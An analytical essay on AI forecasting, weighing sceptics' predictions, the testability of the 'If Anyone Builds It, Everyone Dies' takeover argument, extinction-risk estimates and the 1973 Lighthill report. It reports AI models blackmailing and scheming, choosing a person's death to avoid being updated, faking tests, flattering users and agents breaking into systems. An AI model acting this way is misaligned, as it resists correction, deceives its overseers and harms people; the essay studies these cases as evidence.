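Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves. If the winning move must lead by three votes, the vote is wrong about once in a billion, so the chance of getting a million moves all right is 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The method depends on the calls making different mistakes, and one awkward move took 18 rounds of voting. It also depends on people to split up the task and supply the strategy. But the Apple team had reported that models fail even when given a method, and this system followed one for a million moves.

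### From "failed" to "cannot"

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that systems built on language models can never carry out long procedures. If they can't, the failures in Apple's tests were certain. If they can, failures might still have been 70% likely, because these were early models and the format was awkward. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so the failures raise the reader's estimate only to 59%. The million-move result is a direct counterexample to the claim. A sceptic can fairly answer that a million separate calls and a vote-counting program are not "a language model", but this makes the claim much narrower, because it no longer covers the whole systems that companies can sell.

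Failures would be stronger evidence of a permanent limit if they persisted however testers phrased the task and appeared in models from many developers, while scores leveled off from one generation to the next. A mathematical proof would be stronger still. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that the simplest neural networks had severe limits, and it still holds. They also doubted that more complex networks would do much better, but that extrapolation proved wrong, and Marcus himself calls it unduly pessimistic in hindsight.

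Scores have kept rising since 2025. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on logic puzzles that take many dependent steps. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking solved 6.0% without outside feedback, and its successor, Opus 4.6, solved 27.3%. Even 27.3% is poor, and letting the model check its work along the way raised its score by only about five points. But companies have since released stronger models, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Reasoning models in late 2026 can solve much harder problems than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but they still make mistakes on puzzles with clear rules.

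Marcus explains the failures by arguing, as he has since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. Testing this requires saying beforehand which problems lie outside that range. The Apple team guessed that models did badly on River Crossing because the web has few examples of the puzzle with many pairs, but nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. If every success is counted as inside the range and every failure as outside it, the theory can explain any result, just as Adler's theory could explain any patient.

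### Dated and testable statements by sceptics

Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) argued that making neural networks larger would not lead to trustworthy AI. In one example, GPT-3 continued a story about someone pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice by adding that the drinker was now dead. The text is more cautious than the title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns, and claims hedged this way are compatible with almost any outcome. He was more specific when he reported that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

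The title of Marcus's essay was wrong about deep learning. In mid-2025, deep learning models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Fortune, 2026). The text held up better, because much of the gain in reasoning came from new ways of training and using models as well as from size. Marcus later said in an interview in Communications of the ACM that the essay was about "why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". On that reading, nobody can show that the essay is wrong until somebody builds AGI, and perhaps not even then, if the builders did anything besides scaling.

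Marcus also argued in 2022 that AI would need to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-following that ordinary software does. He deserves some credit, because the Riemann proof came from such a hybrid, in which a neural network wrote code and a conventional program checked it. But he did not specify how much of a system has to be symbolic, so he can count nearly any success as support. AI Fans' *Gary Marcus*, a list of his writing, includes an April 2026 post whose subtitle claims "vindication" for the Apple paper.

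Marcus grades his own predictions about as generously as Kurzweil does. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason*, written before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he declared that scaling had run out and that all 25 of his predictions for 2025 seemed to be "on track". GPT-5 disappointed many people, and Fortune (2025) treated this as a warning sign of an AI bubble. Eleven months later the same magazine wrote that AI's progress on unsolved mathematics had "compounded rapidly since mid-2025", so the poor reception of one product had been weak evidence that progress was stalling.

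In a New York Times essay in March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued that programs like ChatGPT have built-in defects because they do not learn language or reason as people do. They wrote that such programs "may well" take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with John. Today's chatbots explain the sentence correctly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, links to the essay as an example of saying that AI can't do things it can do. The programs' progress has not refuted Chomsky's broader view that they reveal little about how children learn to speak, because that view doesn't depend on how well they perform.

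The clearest miss is about mathematics. In April 2025, Davis and Marcus (2025) reasonably criticised the tests of the time, warning in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that models may already have seen the questions in training. But that July, Marcus made a judgement about the future when he called Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". AI systems settled two Millennium Prize problems within the next 17 months. Schmidt's later wording was vaguer. According to The Harvard Crimson (2025), he said in December that many people believed there would be "AI mathematicians in the next year". This was correct if the phrase means a system that can prove important theorems under expert guidance, but wrong if it means a replacement for a working mathematician, since the best model failed on most of Epoch AI's open problems.

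### Where the sceptics were right

Marcus has said for years that language models are unreliable, and this claim has held up better than his forecasts. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested three leading models on 149 puzzles designed to expose reliance on familiar ones. The models solved 30% to 48% of the puzzles without their thinking modes and 54% to 60% with them, which still left many errors. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on factual questions. Thinking made most models more accurate and less likely to invent answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash invented more.

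Both studies are more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher. The million-move experiment suggests why unreliability is still a problem. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would look almost perfect on most tests, but would very likely make a mistake somewhere in a job of several thousand steps. The outcome depends on whether anything catches the mistake. In mathematics, Lean can reject a bad proof, but lawyers and doctors have no such checker. Unreliability is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon work unsupervised in such jobs, but it gives little reason to expect AI's best results to stop improving.

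### Scepticism in late 2026

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, still defends the strong version. Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that simply scaling language models "won't be nearly enough". He calls recursive self-improvement a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He is right that Good's argument does not explain how to build anything. But METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress has about doubled, mostly because of AI, which is the kind of technical evidence he accuses his opponents of avoiding.

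One of Newport's earlier arguments was easier to check. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, written in autumn 2025, he compared people who worry about superintelligence to someone lecturing on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. As evidence, he said the best coding models seemed to struggle with anything beyond "basic vibe coding demos", meaning small programs people make by describing what they want. In the September 2026 essay, he reaches the same conclusion, even though he now describes AI agents as a common technology that millions of software developers use every day with minimal issues.

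Newport also gives no date. A commenter on the earlier essay, a safety researcher who shares his doubts about language models, asked whether he thinks superintelligence is impossible or merely more than 20 years away. The commenter thought any probability from 20% to 80% was reasonable for its arrival within 20 years. If Newport gave a probability, people could at least compare his view with others. He would also need to define "simply scaling", because companies already combine larger models with new training methods, tools and teams of agents. If one of them built a superintelligence that way, Newport could say that it had done more than scale. His view could be proven wrong if he named the methods he thinks will fall short and a year by which they will have stalled.

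Williams, a philosopher, defends a milder scepticism. He breaks the case for superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. He accepts the direction of all three but expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be patchier and less powerful, and social change to be more gradual. He admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive.

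Getting the direction of progress right is a weak test of a forecast. In 1965 Good was right that machines would help design machines, but wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Williams's doubts about speed are easier to test with numbers attached. He would be wrong if AI systems did most AI research by 2028 and economic growth then left its historical range within a few years. He would look right if AI automated much of the research but progress stayed near its present pace because experiments still needed time and computing power. The lack of any large economic effect so far fits his view of the third claim. He could also be wrong in the opposite way, if the scores of new models levelled off for several years, and then Newport would be closer to right.

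## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the charge that it cannot be tested

Newport and Williams doubt that superintelligence will come soon or change everything quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask what would happen if it came, and they mean the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", every person on Earth will die. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky also works, and he wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Several critics say the book's claim is not science because nobody could test it.

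### The argument in six premises

Much of the book consists of parables and invented stories, but the argument beneath them is short.

1. Companies can build a superintelligence with methods like today's, and they will do so unless governments stop them. (Prediction)
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because solving long problems requires it. (Mostly conceptual)
3. Training gives an AI system drives that its makers did not choose and cannot foresee, even if it behaves well in ordinary conditions. (Empirical)
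4. Hardly any of these drives would leave people alive if a superintelligence pursued them to the full. (Mostly conceptual)
5. Nobody could stop a superintelligence that acted against people. (Prediction)
6. Developers cannot find and repair the fault in time, because tests on weaker systems do not show how a superintelligence will behave. (Partly empirical, partly prediction)

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". A system that can get a factory built has to notice obstacles and find ways round them, whatever we call its persistence.

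The argument depends most on its premise about drives. Engineers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, a process called gradient descent, rather than by writing aims into it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares therefore describes such systems as "grown not crafted". He and Yudkowsky compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. People's desires served that end well but only coincided with it, so birth rates collapsed after people invented birth control.

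*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might create a bad future. This example doesn't fully support the fourth premise, because a dull future with people in it is not extinction.

### The charge of pseudoscience

The investor Marc Andreessen made this charge against people who fear an AI catastrophe in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He asked what their testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it, and he called their position non-scientific. Applied literally to the book, the charge is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make a universal claim about superintelligences built by present methods, so one such system that left humanity alive for a few decades would refute it. That makes the claim bold by Popper's standard. It is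 hard to test in practice because nobody should run the experiment, and if the book is right, nobody would survive to report the result.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, make a better version of the charge. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but object that the theory predicts nothing about weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about the dangers of AI long before language models appeared and, according to Barnett and colleagues, did not foresee that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly. When friendly systems arrived, the two men said their theory had always allowed for them.

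Barnett and colleagues compare the book's argument to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, and no amount of friendliness rules that out, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They consider the book's method closer to theology than to science, because it predicts an apocalypse through long reasoning about an all-powerful being that does not exist.

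Their essay also makes the opposite complaint. They write that millions of people use AI every day, yet we rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone, even though the theory "would most naturally predict" that we would. If so, the theory's prediction has failed, which would make the theory wrong rather than unfalsifiable. The two complaints are compatible only if the criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares retreat whenever evidence goes against them. Lakatos made that criticism of degenerating research programmes, and judging whether it applies here requires looking at how Yudkowsky and Soares handle evidence.

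Steven Pinker's attack is broader. In 2023, he described talk of AI's threat to human existence as a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). In September 2026, he declined Scott Alexander's challenge to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called most of the doom scenarios preposterous and said that bets should be about verifiable predictions.

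Pinker's long essay two months later, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), criticizes Alexander and AI 2027 more than the book. It opens with the scenario's ending, in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker sets this beside Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. He is right that such a detailed story is very unlikely to come true as written, but Alexander's figure covers extinction by any route, so the improbability of one route barely affects it.

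In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied by applying the demand for verifiable predictions to Pinker himself. Alexander recalls that in 2023 Pinker said chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". These remarks damage Pinker's record as a forecaster of what AI can do, but they don't weaken his doubts about drives and takeovers, because a more capable system is not necessarily hostile.

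Academic work on the subject has its own weaknesses. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233, and after they removed duplicates and off-topic papers, at least two of them read each of the remaining 81. AGI remained "notoriously ill-defined" in these papers. Some authors assumed that machines would become conscious, and almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. The reviewers concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are.

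That search took place a year before the book came out, and it excluded books and blogs, where most of this debate happens. Some of its findings also apply to the book less than others. None of the book's six premises requires a conscious machine. A shortage of chips or money would affect whether and when somebody builds a superintelligence, but the book's main claim is about what happens if somebody does.

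### What the authors count as evidence

In *Superintelligence*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio replied to a January 2022 newspaper article that had repeated, from another author, Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in this century. Bengio wrote that such forecasts have no scientific basis and that readers should be warier of more exact ones. He was confident that people can build machines smarter than themselves, since the brain is a machine and shows that its own level of intelligence is possible. But he thought it far from certain that anyone could build machines wildly smarter than us.

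The book's main claim gives no date, so it avoids the fault Bengio criticised. But Yudkowsky and Soares are as certain about the outcome as the newspaper was about the date, and none of the confident statements Bengio lists is nearly as strong as "everyone dies".

Their own account of the evidence is in If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They argue that friendliness towards ordinary users proves little, because companies train chatbots until they seem friendly. Behaviour in unusual situations matters more, and they list six cases:

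- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- Nine out of ten models chose to let a person die, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented, to avoid being updated.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks by faking tests.
- xAI's Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
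- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases as far as psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these six cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. They do not name a result that would make them give up the theory. They also warn that lessons from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence at all. If we can learn little about a superintelligence from today's models, the six cases are also weaker evidence for the theory.

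Yudkowsky and Soares deal with contrary evidence in a similar way. Some experiments suggest that training a model in one good behaviour tends to bring others. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they reply that a model switches between personas and that what matters is what selects the persona. The reply is reasonable on its own. But Barnett and colleagues are right that no pattern of conduct can count against the theory if friendly conduct is always treated as a persona and unfriendly conduct is always treated as the model's real character.

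Yudkowsky and Soares could answer this charge by saying in advance what they expect. Suppose researchers learned to read a model's aims from its internal workings and to predict from them how it would act in new situations. If the aims were the intended ones, and the predictions held as models grew more capable, that would be strong evidence against the premise about drives. MIRI does make a prediction about timing. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, it states that it would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than twenty years away. That makes the first premise testable, but only over many years.

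### Observations for and against each premise

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that has not happened, but several of the premises concern systems that exist.

| Premise | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods can produce superintelligence | An internal OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem; METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled | The best model solved only five of Epoch AI's 68 open Erdős problems |
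| It will pursue goals persistently | AI agents work on software tasks that take skilled people hours | The agents mostly work towards goals that people set |
| Training produces unintended drives | The six cases above | Most models serve most users well |
| Such drives leave no room for people | Nine of ten models accepted a death in Anthropic's invented scenario | No model has shown a settled aim that excludes people |
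| Nobody could stop it | Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security holes | AI depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs |
| Developers can't repair the fault in time | Companies train models to look friendly, which can hide faults | Anthropic found Opus 4's worst conduct before release and reduced it |

The evidence about drives is the richest and the most disputed. Barnett and colleagues argue that the six cases show human drives, not alien ones, since Hitler, for example, was a person. But almost any misconduct has a human precedent, so a theory of "human drives" could also fit nearly any case. The book's supplement also mentions a Claude model that, when playing Minecraft, kept walling players into a small box to protect them, though the source is a post on X. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent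 human would also be dangerous.

Their objection to the comparison with evolution is stronger. Evolution acts only on the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like a child's learning. For example, children who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm, adds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness.

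The chatbots that fed users' delusions would readily explain, in another conversation, why that is harmful. They had the concept but did not act on it, so training evidently does leave faults that nobody intended. The book makes the much stronger claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Strange episodes like these do little to support that claim over the view that training mostly works. If they were 95% likely under the book's theory and 80% likely under the other view, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2.

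The trend across model generations would be more informative. Anthropic reported that extreme actions such as blackmail were rare and hard to elicit in the final version of Claude Opus 4, but more common than in earlier models. Training had made these actions less common within one model, but they had become more common from one generation to the next. This is a single comparison, from the company that tests for such conduct most. Ten more comparisons, using the same tests on models that could not tell they were being tested, would be substantial evidence about who is right.

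METR's investigators reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI agent also breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) treats the Medicare breach as an ordinary security problem and argues that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Korman's reading and the book's both predict break-ins, so such incidents are weak evidence about what a much more capable system would want, though they are good evidence that developers do not fully control their agents.

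The premise about repairing faults in time is partly true by definition: if anyone builds a system able to overpower humanity, nobody will have tested a system with that ability before the first one. Whether developers can learn enough from weaker systems is a factual question. Barnett and colleagues point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, giving people time to notice and correct problems.

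Much therefore depends on how long the middle range lasts. A commenter on *The Problem*, a MIRI text that sets out the argument, thought that allowing a few years in which AI merely competes with human professionals "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover". If the pace METR found at Anthropic holds, that period will be shorter. The middle range also helps only if people can see the faults in AI systems. People caught the clumsy deceptions of 2025, which favours Goertzel's expectation of early stumbles over Bostrom's of a sudden turn, but nobody can know how many deceptions went unnoticed.

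### "Manageable" under the same test

Optimists also make a claim about systems that do not exist. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the stated and unstated premises behind opinions voiced on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared two guests in detail, Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what the technology can do now. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, and evidence can bear on both questions.

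LeCun expects that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that it will work like a spam filter. In 2025, however, some users' own assistants fed their delusions. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The leading company was at most about two months ahead of its rivals at the end of 2025, but Anthropic has since held back stronger models and redacted information that might help rivals go faster. He is right that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Many came only after the harm, though, and the book argues that the harm from superintelligence would be irreversible.

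Yampolskiy's argument also has a gap, because being unable to guarantee safety forever does not make disaster probable. He compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, since it would require enormously complex software to run without a single error for a century or more. But aircraft already fly on software that nobody has proved free of bugs.

The claim that the risk is "manageable" is harder to refute than the claim that "everyone dies", because it comes with no date, capability level or amount of damage that would count as failure. An optimist can therefore take every incident short of catastrophe as proof that people notice problems and fix them. Barnett and colleagues argue this way when they credit the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 to repeated patching. The patching was real, but it doesn't by itself show that patching will work on a system able to resist it. Optimists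 could make their claim testable by predicting, for example, how often a leading model will sabotage its overseers in concealed tests in 2028, and by stating what figure would change their minds.

### Where probabilities of extinction come from

People on both sides ask for a number, and many researchers give one.

| Source of estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon | None given | Over 90% |
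| Scott Alexander | Extinction by AI | None given | 20–33% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year | About 20% |
| More than half of 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | At least 10% |
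| An anonymous alignment researcher | Extinction | By 2100 | 25% |
| The same researcher | Permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 85% |

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) gives the figures for Hubinger and Shlegeris, and AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* gives the anonymous researcher's. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites the survey to rebut the suspicion that warnings are marketing, since most of the researchers surveyed were academics with no company affiliation.

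Much of the variation arises because the estimates are for different events. The anonymous researcher's estimate more than triples when "extinction" becomes "disempowerment". That researcher believes our descendants will become bizarre to us with or without AI, and that AI speeds up the change, which is a different worry from a hostile takeover. Deadlines matter as much. If Shlegeris's 20% applied to each year, the chance over a decade would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Hubinger's "over 10%" is consistent with that, but the two men were describing different disasters, so the numbers don't show how far they disagree.

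The rest comes from how much confidence people have in each premise. Since the conclusion needs all six, its probability is the product of six probabilities, each judged on the assumption that the earlier premises hold:

| Confidence in each premise | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | 90% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

When the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, two people who assign 90% and 70% to each step end up far apart. MIRI's figure requires near certainty at every step, which the evidence about drives and the middle range does not justify. But Pinker's objection to chains of assumptions does not bring the product close to zero unless one doubts the individual steps. The method is easy to manipulate, because splitting one premise into three lowers the product. It also leaves out disasters that happen in other ways, such as a person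 using AI to make a weapon.

None of these numbers is based on a record of similar events, and forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has shown almost no relation to their beliefs about long-term risk. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, though its author later wished to either drop or better defend the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. Markets can't provide a check either, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die.

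### Using the numbers in policy

Robbins (2026) writes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the quarrel, that Pinker calls these estimates "moods with decimal points". Bareis and colleagues object that numbers make speculation seem precise and make those who state them look like experts who can calculate the future. One paper in their review put the risk at about 0.05% if developers rely on a particular kind of AI agent, but no observation could distinguish that figure from 0.5%.

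"A real possibility" can mean 1% to the speaker and 40% to a minister, whereas if two advisers give numbers, it is at least clear when they disagree. Governments also cannot avoid judging the risk, because doing nothing is sensible only if the risk is low enough. Bengio's argument for early regulation does not depend on a probability. He wrote that, since nobody knows how fast AI will advance, it is best to start on the rules right away.

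Officials can use estimates of extinction risk without trusting any of them by checking whether a decision changes across the plausible range. Suppose a safety rule would remove one-hundredth of the risk. With eight billion people alive, it would save 72 million lives on average if the risk is 90%, eight million if it is 10%, and 40,000 if it is 0.05%. A cheap rule, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, is worth having at all three figures. But people would die if an international ban on superintelligence research delayed medical discoveries, so the case for a ban depends heavily on which figure is right.

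The one-hundredth is also a guess, and the weakest point in the calculation. Anyone can justify almost any measure by multiplying a tiny probability by eight billion and assuming that the measure works. An official who hears a figure for extinction risk should therefore also ask how much the proposed measure would reduce that risk, and what evidence supports that estimate. This evidence is often easier to get, because researchers can test on existing models whether a safeguard catches the faults it is designed for.

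## How claims about AI moved research money and policy, in 1973 and since 2023

Governments were deciding how much to spend on AI long before anyone gave them estimates of the probability that it would cause human extinction. Some of the earliest forecasts they heard came from the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In a November 1957 talk, published in 1958, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also expected that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that one would write music critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

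The chess forecast had a date and an event that anyone could check, and it was badly wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast instead of ten. In 1996 a program proved an algebra conjecture that had been open since the 1930s, though on a strict reading of "important", the first qualifying theorems might not have come until 2026. The other two forecasts were too vague to score precisely, but neither had come true by 1967 on any ordinary reading.

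Simon went further in 1960, predicting that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations", as the historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). Simon thought a growing share of the remaining workers would be "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers". The date was wrong, but his guess that physical work would be hard to automate looks better now that AI can prove theorems but still can't nurse a patient.

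Forecasts like these mattered because early AI research needed expensive computers, had little to sell, and relied on a handful of sponsors. Haigh argues that the field's health depended on persuading those sponsors that spectacular success was close. He adds that the American defence agency ARPA reportedly outspent all of the world's other AI funders combined, and gave out the money without formal competitions or promised results. Sponsors could also lose faith quickly, as when American money for machine translation dried up after a government panel criticised it in 1966.

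### Lighthill's two months

Britain's Science Research Council had a growing number of applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to survey the field as an outsider. He spent about two months on it, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he had charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

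The council published the survey, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of research that automated particular jobs and of computer models of the brain. He objected to the work in between, which he called "building robots", although it included programs that played chess or moved simulated blocks around a table. The researchers doing this work hoped to find general principles of intelligence.

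Lighthill's main argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trying possibilities has to search more of them with every step it looks ahead. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. The programs that worked avoided this because people had given them detailed knowledge of one subject. A successful chess program, for example, relied on a formula people had written to judge how good a position was. Lighthill concluded that such successes did not amount to general intelligence, which seemed "as remote as ever".

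Lighthill also criticized the field's record and recommended comparing past predictions with performance before believing new ones. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of good county club players, and masters beat them easily.

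The council did not want a neutral answer. Agar shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) links to the council's worries about cost. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Because the report was likely to be hostile whatever the state of the field, its hostility alone is weak evidence that the field was doing badly. But the steer does not affect the facts Lighthill cited, such as the standard of chess programs, which anyone could check.

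John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the survey left out the field's main purpose, which was to study how problems can be solved, whether the solver is made of neurons or transistors. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, made a similar objection in the published volume. He proposed that the letter B, Lighthill's label for the disputed category, should stand for basic research instead of a bridge.

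McCarthy also conceded that AI research suffered from "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact, often without explaining how the program worked. He acknowledged that some inventors of general methods had published predictions that failed, and wished they would express their hopes more cautiously. He had bet £250 himself that chess programs would do better by 1978, and he lost.

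### What Lighthill got right, and what the cuts cost

Lighthill refused to speculate about anything after 2000, so his judgements are easier to grade than most.

| Lighthill's judgement in 1972 | What happened |
|---|---|
| General systems that learn for themselves from a large store of knowledge are unrealistic this century | Right |
| Programs succeed only if people supply detailed knowledge of the subject | Largely right for decades, but today's leading systems learn from vast amounts of general text |
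| Reading handwriting is "completely out of reach" | Wrong: machines were reading handwritten bank cheques by the late 1990s |
| The money spent on recognising ordinary speech was "wholly wasted" | Too harsh: shops were selling dictation software for continuous speech by 1997 |
| Prospects are poor for translation programs versatile enough to sell | Wrong in the long run |

Lighthill was right about the largest question but wrong about some of the practical problems, where he had more evidence. He had thought machines could learn only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, but progress on handwriting and speech came largely from methods that learned from examples. Like Kurzweil, he judged his own forecasts favorably. Agar's notes list a 1986 interview with him titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

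An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill's report describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next major British effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing project. The following month, two Cambridge scientists, one of whom had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill denied that he had done harm, telling the council in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish because the university had since sidelined Michie.

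Geoffrey Hinton finished a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in the 1970s, struggled to find funding in Britain and left for the United States. His later work there and in Canada helped make today's AI systems possible. Britain's loss is hard to blame on Lighthill's report alone. Lighthill had approved of computer models of the brain, so a funder who followed his advice closely might have supported Hinton. But a general loss of confidence in a field can also hurt the work that a critical report approves of.

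The American funding cuts had other causes too. In 1973 Congress, worried about the military's hold on universities, barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military use. This hurt the few laboratories that had received large grants through informal agreements. Haigh doubts that the field as a whole shrank. Membership of the main American computing society's special interest group on AI was 1,241 in 1973, about twice its 1969 level, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, but these figures don't fit the usual story that Lighthill started a worldwide "AI winter".

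Large-scale funding returned in the 1980s. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear of Japan, and the programme failed to meet its goals. A sequel to Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM describes a government-funded bubble in expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supplied. After the bubble burst, AI went into a two-decade slump. Funders had been too pessimistic in the 1970s and were too optimistic in the 1980s, and the second error led to the longer slump.

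### From an open letter to an institute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. The signatories wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited, among other sources, a Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The model's exam results were impressive, although some of the questions might have been in its training data. But "general tasks" was an overstatement. METR later estimated that GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that took a skilled person around five minutes.

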